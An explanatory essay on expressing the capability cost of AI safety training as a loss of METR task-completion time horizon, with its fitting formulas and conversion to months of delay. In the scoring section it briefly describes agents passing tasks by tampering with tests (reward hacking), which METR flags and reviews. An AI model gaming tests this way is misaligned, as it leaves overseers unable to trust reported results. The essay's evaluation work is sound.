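# Measuring the capability cost of safety training as a change in task-completion time horizon

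## The cost of safety training and the choice of a unit

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the result of each action so the model can choose the next one, until the job is done or the run ends. Developers train the underlying model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards some behavior and discourages other behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that models learn in this second stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Because an agent's skills and safe habits come partly from the same stage of training,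 changing one can disturb the other.

A safety restriction is any training change that a developer makes for safety and whose effect on capability it wants to measure. Suppose a company trains its coding agent to stop and ask a person before it takes a risky action, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. The agent will probably do less damage, but it may also finish less work, because it stops at harmless steps or drops a good plan that contains one risky step.

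To find out how much less, the company can train two versions of the model that differ only in the restriction, and give both the same tasks. The version without the restriction is the baseline model and the other is the restricted model. If the restricted model also had an extra month of coding practice, the comparison would mix the harm from the restriction with the benefit of the practice, and the company might wrongly conclude that the restriction had not reduced the model's capability.

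Developers want this figure before they pay for a full training run, because the run is expensive and a trained habit can't be switched off like an external content filter; removing it takes more training. It makes sense to try the restriction on a smaller or shorter run first and estimate the figure from that. Researchers can use the pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. But as Kaplan points out, this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If the company teaches its stop-and-ask rule in that later stage, the models with and without the rule have the same pretraining loss, even if the rule changes how well the agent works. To measure that change, developers have to run both agents on tasks and count how many each completes.

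### The alignment tax

What a developer gives up to make an AI system safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The Alignment Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines it as the extra cost of making sure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This includes developers' time and computing power as well as lost performance. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance. Real cases presumably fall in between. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting the tax paid, for instance by persuading or coordinating developers, and reducing it through better methods. Either is hard to plan without some idea of how large the tax is.

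For lost performance alone, the standard measure is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training and subtract its score on the same tests afterwards. In terms of the two models above:

alignment tax = score of the baseline model − score of the restricted model

If the baseline model passes 70 percent of the tests and the restricted model passes 65 percent, the tax is five points. A before-and-after comparison attributes to safety training the effects of everything that happened in between, including any general practice the model received, whereas a matched pair isolates the effect of the restriction.

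One mechanism behind the tax is interference, which Sun and colleagues set out to reduce. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves the current objective. Some directions that improve safety also disturb parameters that earlier skills depend on, so a step toward safer behavior can make the model a little worse at, say, writing code. Sun and colleagues also list other factors, including the choice of training data, poorly calibrated refusals, the settings of the training algorithm and the sensitivity of the benchmarks. Because of benchmark sensitivity, some of the tax measured by subtracting scores may come from the test.

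### What a five-point loss means

Suppose two developers each subtract their agent's success rate after safety training from its rate before, and both report a tax of five percentage points. The first agent's success rate fell from 95 percent to 90, so its failures doubled, from one task in twenty to one in ten. The second agent's success rate fell from 50 percent to 45, so its failures rose by only a tenth.

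The tax also depends on which tasks are in the test. If a restriction reduces an agent's successes by ten on a hundred tasks of medium difficulty, the tax is ten percentage points. Adding a hundred trivial tasks that both the restricted and unrestricted models always pass lowers the tax to five points, though neither model has changed. A developer could make almost any tax look small this way, even unintentionally.

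Part of the trouble is that percentages crowd together near 0 and 100. The logit, a standard statistical transformation, stretches them out. If p is the probability that an agent completes a given task, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). At 80 percent, the agent succeeds four times for every failure, so the odds are 4 and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. At 50 percent the odds are even and the logit is 0, and at 20 percent the logit is about −1.39. The five-point loss from 50 to 45 percent lowers the logit by 0.20, while the one from 95 to 90 percent lowers it by 0.75, nearly four times as much.

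Using logits does not help if a test has no tasks hard enough to separate the models. If both models pass every task, the measured capability loss is zero, and a developer cannot tell whether the restriction was harmless or the test was too easy to detect the harm. A test that both models fail completely has the same defect. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing language models, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems' scores are so close together that it barely separates them, which can happen well below 100 percent. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that in this range a small gap may be no larger than the effect of prompt wording or of test questions that leaked into the training data. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks,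 of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These checks matter because, on a hundred independent tasks tried once each, chance alone typically moves a score near 50 percent by about five points.

Logits are also hard to interpret. A manager who hears that a restriction lowers a model's performance by 0.2 logits can't tell whether the loss is minor or would make the product unviable.

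### Task length as a unit

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents in a different unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit Richard Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick. They had people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, then worked out each agent's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

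The tasks illustrate what the unit means. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. It takes 8 hours to rewrite part of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a GPU.

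METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a two-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. "Half the time" describes an average across tasks, so an agent may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

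Time is an attractive unit for measuring the capability lost to a safety restriction, partly because people already plan work in it. A developer who learns that a restriction shortens the horizon from four hours to two can ask which jobs take between two and four hours and what it would cost to give them back to employees. Companies have begun to describe their own systems this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the company's goal of an automated "research intern" partly by tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46 percent of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range.

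The unit also puts weak and strong models on one scale, whereas most benchmarks are too hard for weak models or too easy for strong ones. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR's updated figures had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. The unit also works when a model is handicapped. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found a 50 percent horizon of roughly three minutes for models like GPT-5.5 on a set of 43 benchmarks.

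A range from seconds to a week calls for a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. Going from 5 minutes to 10 covers the same distance as going from 4 hours to 8, because each is a doubling. The increase from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings. Losses are counted the same way, so an agent whose horizon falls from four hours to two has lost one doubling, and so has an agent whose horizon falls from ten minutes to five. These two agents may not have lost the same amount of ability, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

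Small differences in per-step reliability also have larger effects on long tasks. For example, a baseline model might get each step right 99 percent of the time and a restricted model 98 percent. On a test of single steps, the tax is one percentage point, which most developers would ignore. If one wrong step ruins the job and errors are independent, the two models complete 90 and 82 percent of ten-step jobs, and 37 and 13 percent of hundred-step jobs. The baseline model has a 50 percent chance of completing a job of about 69 steps, while the restricted model has the same chance at about 34 steps, so its horizon is half as long.

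Real agents tolerate errors better than this, because they can notice a mistake and repair it. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its 32 failures (on harder tasks, since it failed fewer of the easy ones). A stop-and-ask rule could plausibly add to this early stopping, because every risky step is another occasion to halt, long jobs tend to contain more such steps, and halting means failing in a test where nobody answers the agent's question. METR's definition of a long task suits measuring this effect, because it excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

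Horizons in hours still need careful interpretation, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work and the human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmark-based horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large would make forecasts of which jobs an agent can take over unreliable. It matters less when comparing two models on the same tasks, because inflating both horizons by the same factor doesn't change their ratio, but the factor may differ between a cautious agent and a bold one.

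The time horizon can also saturate, because estimating it requires tasks that the agent fails, and very long tasks are scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, according to Faisal, but a restriction that halved such a model's horizon could go undetected with an interval that wide.

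A developer who accepts the unit still needs a rule for converting raw results, a list of tasks that each model passed or failed, into the horizon ratio, which is the restricted model's horizon divided by the baseline model's. The rule uses a fitted curve that relates each agent's success probability to the time tasks take humans, so the same loss of success can shorten the horizon a little or a lot depending on how steeply the curve falls. The ratio may also depend on choices unrelated to the restriction, such as the success threshold used to define the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. The choice of threshold does not affect the ratio if a restriction shortens both horizons by the same factor. Otherwise, or if the fitted curve has the wrong shape, two analysts with identical data could report different ratios for the same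 safety measure.

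## How a time horizon is estimated

METR builds a set of tasks, pays skilled people to complete them while being timed, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that converts the agent's passes and failures into a number of hours. A developer measuring the effect of a safety restriction needs to collect the tasks and human times only once, but has to run two agents, one built on the baseline model and one on the restricted model, and fit a curve for each. Some choices in this process can make a restriction appear to reduce capability when it doesn't, or hide a real reduction.

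### Tasks and human times

The suite that Kwa and colleagues used in March 2025 had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, supplied seven, each of which counts as eight hours. The remaining 66 are single steps in a software developer's work and take between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these 66 so that the suite could also measure models from before 2023.

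Each task consists of written instructions, a place to submit an answer and a program that scores it. Fithian explains that people and agents work from the same set-up, so a person starts out knowing no more about the project than the agent does.

METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean suits a scale that counts doublings, because 60 minutes is one doubling above 30 and one doubling below 120.

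The mean excludes failed attempts. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or just over half, so an agent that completes half of the tasks of some length is not obviously worse than the professionals whose times set that length. Excluding failures also tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who finish may be the faster ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that accounting for failed attempts would raise agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

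When nobody has tried a task or too few people have succeeded at it, METR has no usable human completion time and relies on an estimate by a researcher or another expert. Kwa and colleagues used such estimates for 21 tasks in the first suite. According to Fithian, 29 percent of the tasks in the current suite have estimated times.

The estimated horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes, so timing maintainers instead would have given the same agents much shorter horizons.

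### Running and scoring the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, separate from the test, to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then it runs the agent on every task in the test several times, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious results.

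The scaffold alone can change the measured horizon. In January 2026 METR switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Both differences were larger than chance would explain. If a developer had tested GPT-4o with Vivaria as the baseline model and an identical copy with Inspect as the restricted model, it would have recorded a loss of about a third of the horizon, caused entirely by the change of software.

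Even a shared scaffold can favor one of the two models, for instance if the team tunes it on the baseline model alone. A scaffold that replied "go ahead" whenever the restricted model stopped to ask permission might recover many runs that would otherwise fail. Results with and without such replies are both valid, but those without them measure how an agent performs alone, while those with them measure how it performs with a person on hand. The developer has to decide before the test which of these it wants to measure.

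METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks already have pass-or-fail results. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For an HCAST task, the pass mark is the target score that the human participants also tried to reach. For a RE-Bench task, it is the average score that people achieved in runs of seven to nine hours.

Scoring a task as pass or fail discards information about quality. Suppose a restriction makes an agent's programs slightly slower. The slowdown turns a pass into a failure if the baseline model's programs were only just fast enough, but it doesn't change the score if they were much faster than required.

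An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspected cases, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. If a safety restriction teaches a model not to cheat, the restricted model will pass fewer tasks on the raw scores, although it may be just as good at the work. A developer who skipped the review would mistake this drop for a loss of capability.

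### Fitting the success curve

After the runs, METR has a human time and a success rate for every task. It estimates the 50 percent horizon by fitting a smooth curve through all these results. Averaging the lengths of the tasks that the agent completes half the time would be simpler but less reliable, because results for single tasks are erratic. For example, an agent may fail a ten-minute task and pass a three-hour one.

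The method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams. An examiner who uses it usually works out how hard a question is from how many candidates get it wrong. Kwa and colleagues take a task's difficulty from its human time instead, which is why an agent's ability comes out in minutes or hours. Their model of success is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit has to find two numbers for each agent, h and β. Taking the logit of both sides gives a simpler form:

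ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

The logit of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls on longer tasks. Each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 2^β.

If an agent has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The odds are 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks, 1 to 1 on two-hour tasks and 1 to 2 on four-hour tasks, which gives success rates of 80, 67, 50 and 33 percent. An agent with the same 50 percent horizon but a slope of 0.5 would have rates of 67, 59, 50 and 41 percent, so it would do worse on tasks shorter than two hours and better on longer ones.

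METR chooses h and β to make the agent's actual results as probable as possible. Formally, it maximizes a weighted log-likelihood, as METR sets out in a March 2026 note on its statistical methods:

L = Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all the tasks. S is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task, p is the probability of success that the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. If an agent completes a task in six runs out of eight, S is 0.75. A curve that puts p at 0.70 for that task adds −0.57 to the sum (before weighting), while a curve that puts it at 0.95 adds −0.79. The first curve fits this task better because its value is closer to zero. Since S is a rate, running a task eighty times instead of eight makes S more accurate but gives the task no more weight, so extra runs cannot replace extra tasks.

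The weights deal with tasks that resemble each other. METR sorts its tasks into about 80 families, which have between 1 and 20 members, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. With equal weights, a family of 16 similar tasks would have 16 times the influence of a task that stands alone. METR sets each task's weight to

w = 1/√(family size)

Each task in the family of 16 then has a weight of one quarter, and the family has a total weight of 4. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as unrelated and treating them as a single task. With this weighting, a safety restriction that affects only one kind of work can reduce the measured time horizon by more or less, depending on how many tasks of that kind the suite contains.

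METR fits each agent's curve separately. Comparing a baseline model with a restricted one therefore produces four numbers, an h and a β for each model, and the restriction may change h, β or both. The logistic shape is an assumption, and other reasonable curves give somewhat different horizons.

### Reading horizons off the curve

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. Call the rate q and the horizon H_q. Putting q in place of p and H_q in place of t in the logit equation, then solving for H_q, gives

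H_q = h((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

At 50 percent the fraction is 1 and H_50 is simply h. At 80 percent the fraction is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so

H_80 = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has an 80 percent horizon of 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, its 80 percent horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

METR calculates the 80 percent horizon from the h and β it has already fitted to all the tasks, including those the agent nearly always fails, rather than running a separate test. A change in the results on eight-hour tasks can therefore alter β and move the 80 percent horizon, even if the agent does as well as before on the half-hour tasks near that horizon. If a developer reports how much a restriction shortens the horizon at both thresholds, the two figures come from the same fit and are not independent measurements.

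The formula also produces horizons that the data cannot support. For the agent with a slope of 1, it gives a 99 percent horizon of about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. This limits the help available to anyone who wants to give an agent work where one failure in five is too many.

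The formula includes human time but not the agent's running time. If a restriction makes an agent check every step and take twice as long, its horizon stays the same as long as it still completes the same tasks. The slowdown affects the horizon only if some runs now hit the time or token limit. Developers who care about speed or computing costs have to record them separately.

The horizon also doesn't show how a loss is spread over individual tasks, because the curve gives only an average success rate for each length. If a restriction lowers success on two-hour tasks from 50 percent to 40, it may have made the agent a little less reliable on all of them, or it may have turned one task in ten from a sure success into a sure failure. The fitted curve can be the same in both cases. In the second case, the developer may find that the lost tasks all involve deleting files, for example, and may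 be able to narrow the restriction. So it makes sense to keep the results for individual tasks as well as the horizon.

### Changes to the task suite

As agents improved, few tasks were left that they failed. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. According to METR, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the others take.

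The same models had different horizons on the new suite. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Because some horizons rose and others fell, no single factor can convert old horizons into new ones. A developer therefore can't compare a restricted model with its baseline by dividing a horizon from the current suite by one from last year's.

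Time Horizon 1.1 also has an upper limit. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update came out in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

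Such tasks are harder to include because no simple program can tell a good research idea from a poor one. But leaving them out could bias the measured loss of capability from a restriction. METR found in earlier work that agents do substantially worse when their work is assessed as a whole than when it is assessed only by automatic tests. If a restriction harmed an agent's judgment but not its ability to write code that passes tests, an automatically scored suite could miss most of the damage.

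### Published horizons

The table gives horizons at both thresholds for four models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures for GPT-5 and o3 and the 80 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. The 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4 comes from METR's comparison of its two suites. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is an inference from METR's remark that a change to the data would nearly double it, to more than two hours. The last column is calculated from the formula for H_80, rearranged as β = ln 4 / ln(h/H_80).

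| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| o3 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 10 to 11 | about 0.6 |

The first three ratios fall within the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 56 minutes on the original suite, so that range would put its 80 percent horizon between about 9 and 14 minutes.

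Claude Opus 4.6 has a much shallower curve. Its odds of success fall by about a third when task length doubles, whereas o3's fall by nearly half. Its 50 percent horizon is about five times GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon is less than three times GPT-5's. The change of suite accounts for some of this difference, and part of the shallow slope may come from how a logistic curve handles occasional failures on very easy tasks.

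The gap between the thresholds matters in practice for the strongest models. If the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, its 80 percent horizon would be about seven hours with a slope like GPT-5's and less than four with a slope like Claude Opus 4.6's. A company that needs an agent to succeed four times out of five could then rely on it only for tasks of up to a day, or perhaps a morning.

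## From lost success to a shorter horizon and months of delay

The success curve converts a drop in an agent's success rate into a shorter horizon, and the recent growth rate of horizons converts that into months of delay. For example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, close to METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, has an 80 percent horizon of about 71 minutes.

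### The conversion

Suppose a restriction lowers the logit of success by the same amount, δ, at every task length. The restricted model's success curve is then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t) − δ

where h is still the baseline model's horizon. The restricted model's 50 percent horizon is the task length t at which the right-hand side equals zero. Solving for t gives

restricted horizon = h · e^(−δ/β)

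On a graph of the logit against the logarithm of human time, the baseline model's curve is a downward-sloping straight line. The restriction lowers the whole line by δ, which is the same as moving it left by δ/β. A shallow line has to move further left than a steep one to drop by the same amount.

Suppose the example agent's success rate on 12-hour tasks falls from 50 to 45 percent. The logit falls from 0 to −0.20, so δ is 0.20 and δ/β is 0.33. Since e^(−0.33) is 0.72, the horizon shrinks by 28 percent, from 12 hours to 8.6.

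The same restriction lowers the success rate by fewer percentage points on easier tasks. It multiplies the odds of success by 0.82 at every task length, so the success rate falls from 80 to 77 percent on 71-minute tasks and from 95 to 94 percent on five-minute tasks. A developer who tested only five-minute tasks would measure a loss of one percentage point from a restriction that shortens the time horizon by 3.4 hours.

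The δ in the formula is the drop in the logit of the average success rate at a given task length, which can be much smaller than the drop on an individual task. Suppose the agent always completes a third of the 12-hour tasks, always fails another third and completes the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 did near its own horizon. If the restriction affects only the uncertain third, a five-point fall in the average means that success on those tasks falls from 50 to 35 percent, or by 0.62 logits. Using 0.62 in the formula with a β of 0.6 would give a horizon of 4.3 hours, half the correct figure, because that β describes the average curve.

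The formula also assumes that both models have the same slope, although METR normally fits a separate one for each model. Some evidence supports a shared slope. In its March 2026 note, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the remaining results and predicted the omitted ones. Logistic curves with a single slope for all models predicted best, apparently because estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI systems, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Two versions of one model probably resemble each other more than 26 different systems do, so a developer can reasonably fit them together, with one β and two horizons. This does not hold if a restriction harms performance more at some task lengths than at others, because the slope then changes too.

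### What a percentage point costs

If the example agent had a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the fall in success from 50 to 45 percent would shorten its horizon by 18 percent, to 9.8 hours, rather than by 28 percent. A shallow slope makes the loss larger because success then depends only weakly on task length, so tasks have to be shortened more to bring the restricted model back to 50 percent.

For small losses near 50 percent success, one percentage point equals 0.04 logits, so each lost point shortens the horizon by roughly 4/β percent. If the horizon is 12 hours, the first lost point shortens it by about 46 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 28 minutes with a slope of 1. Two developers can therefore measure the same drop in success at the same task length and report quite different losses of horizon, which is a good reason to publish the slope with the result.

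They also need to say which logarithm they used. Nguyen and Fithian measure task length in doublings, so their slope is the fall in the logit each time human time doubles. Dividing that slope by ln 2, about 0.69, gives β. The example agent's slope would be 0.42 on that scale, and using 0.42 in the formula above would give a loss of 38 percent instead of 28.

### Hours, ratios and doublings

The developer can state the loss in hours, as a horizon ratio or in doublings. In absolute time, the example agent loses 3.4 hours at the 50 percent threshold, where its horizon falls from 12 hours to 8.6, but only 20 minutes at the 80 percent threshold, where its horizon falls from 71 minutes to 51. The same restriction might therefore seem severe or trivial, depending on which figure a reader sees.

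The horizon ratio is 0.72 at both thresholds. Moving from the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent one multiplies both models' horizons by the same factor, (1/4)^(1/β), which cancels when the developer divides one by the other. The number of doublings lost is

doublings lost = δ/(β ln 2)

which comes to 0.48 at either threshold.

A loss in hours also depends heavily on the model's original horizon. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. An agent with that horizon and a slope of 0.6 would lose about one minute from the same drop of 0.20 logits. A developer who tracked the loss in hours would see it grow with every new model, even if the restriction always reduced the odds of success by the same proportion.

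Errors in the human times are another reason to avoid stating the loss in hours. ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were too long by that factor, the example agent's true loss would be 1.5 hours instead of 3.4, but the ratio would still be 0.72.

Another advantage of doublings is that they add up. Suppose the developer introduces a second restriction that also lowers the logit by 0.20, and the two don't interact. The horizon falls from 12 hours to 8.6 and then to 6.1. Measured in hours, the second restriction appears to have a smaller effect than the first, 2.4 hours against 3.4, only because it came second. Each restriction shortens the horizon by 0.48 doublings, and together they shorten it by 0.97.

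So it makes sense to report the ratio or the number of doublings, along with the baseline horizon for readers who plan work in hours. Equal ratios need not mean equal losses of ability, but the ratio doesn't change with the threshold or with the order in which a developer adds restrictions.

### From doublings to months

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so each doubling has taken about the same time within a given period. Multiplying the doublings lost by the doubling time gives the delay, or how long the restricted model would need to reach the baseline model's current horizon.

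METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen since 2025. In March 2025, METR first estimated it at about seven months for models released from 2019 onward. In January 2026, after enlarging its task suite, METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The last column of the table applies each estimate to the example agent's loss of 0.48 doublings.

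| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.4 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.1 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.4 months |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | 1.7 months |

Some of this variation comes from the tests. On the original task suite, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165 days, which would make the delay 2.6 months. It fell to 131 days when METR changed the tasks, because the new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The confidence interval on the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, so the delay could be from 1.7 to 2.6 months even if the developer knew the horizon ratio exactly. Errors in the human completion times matter less. ErnestScribbler found that every reanalysis of those times changed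 the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

The choice of period matters more and requires a guess about the future. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By November the best models were completing tasks of about a working week. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimated that the horizon had recently doubled every 3.5 months but predicted a return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't keep doing once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing budget. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. If the doubling time did return to seven months, the example agent's loss would again amount to 3.4 months.

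### What the delay takes for granted

This calculation assumes that the restricted model improves as fast as the trend. Suppose the baseline model's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but the restriction lengthens the doubling time to 4 months. After a year, the gap has grown from 0.48 doublings to 0.82, and the restricted model needs 3.3 months to close it instead of 1.7. A developer who compared the two models only once would not see that the gap was growing.

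A restriction could slow progress in this way if the developer uses its own agents for research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, giving Anthropic's researchers a less capable agent would also delay the next model. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

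The calculation also assumes that the loss of horizon stays constant as models become more capable. Even if a restriction always lowers the logit by 0.20, the loss changes with the slope. At the implied slope of 0.91 for OpenAI's o3, this drop shortens the horizon by 0.32 doublings. At the example agent's slope of 0.6, the loss is 0.48 doublings, or 50% more. The drop in the logit may grow too, for example if a stop-and-ask rule halts more runs as jobs get longer. A developer who tries a restriction on a small model first may therefore underestimate the loss for the full-sized model.

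When the trend is faster, the same capability loss converts to fewer months of delay. The delay is 3.4 months under the March 2025 estimate and 1.7 months under the November 2026 one. The lower figure is correct as a waiting time, because the restricted model catches up sooner when progress is fast, but rivals also gain more in each of those months. If a competitor releases the same model without the restriction on the same day, its horizon is 40 percent longer whatever the doubling time is. A developer who reported only months could therefore conclude that its safety training had become more efficient when only the pace of the field had changed. That pace is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues quote a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate for Anthropic's progress, which would reduce a one-year delay at the historical rate to between four and nine months.

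The trend on METR's tasks may also not apply to a company's own work. Naam argues that the 80 percent horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If horizons on real work took twice as long to double as on METR's tasks, the example agent's delay would be about 3.5 months.

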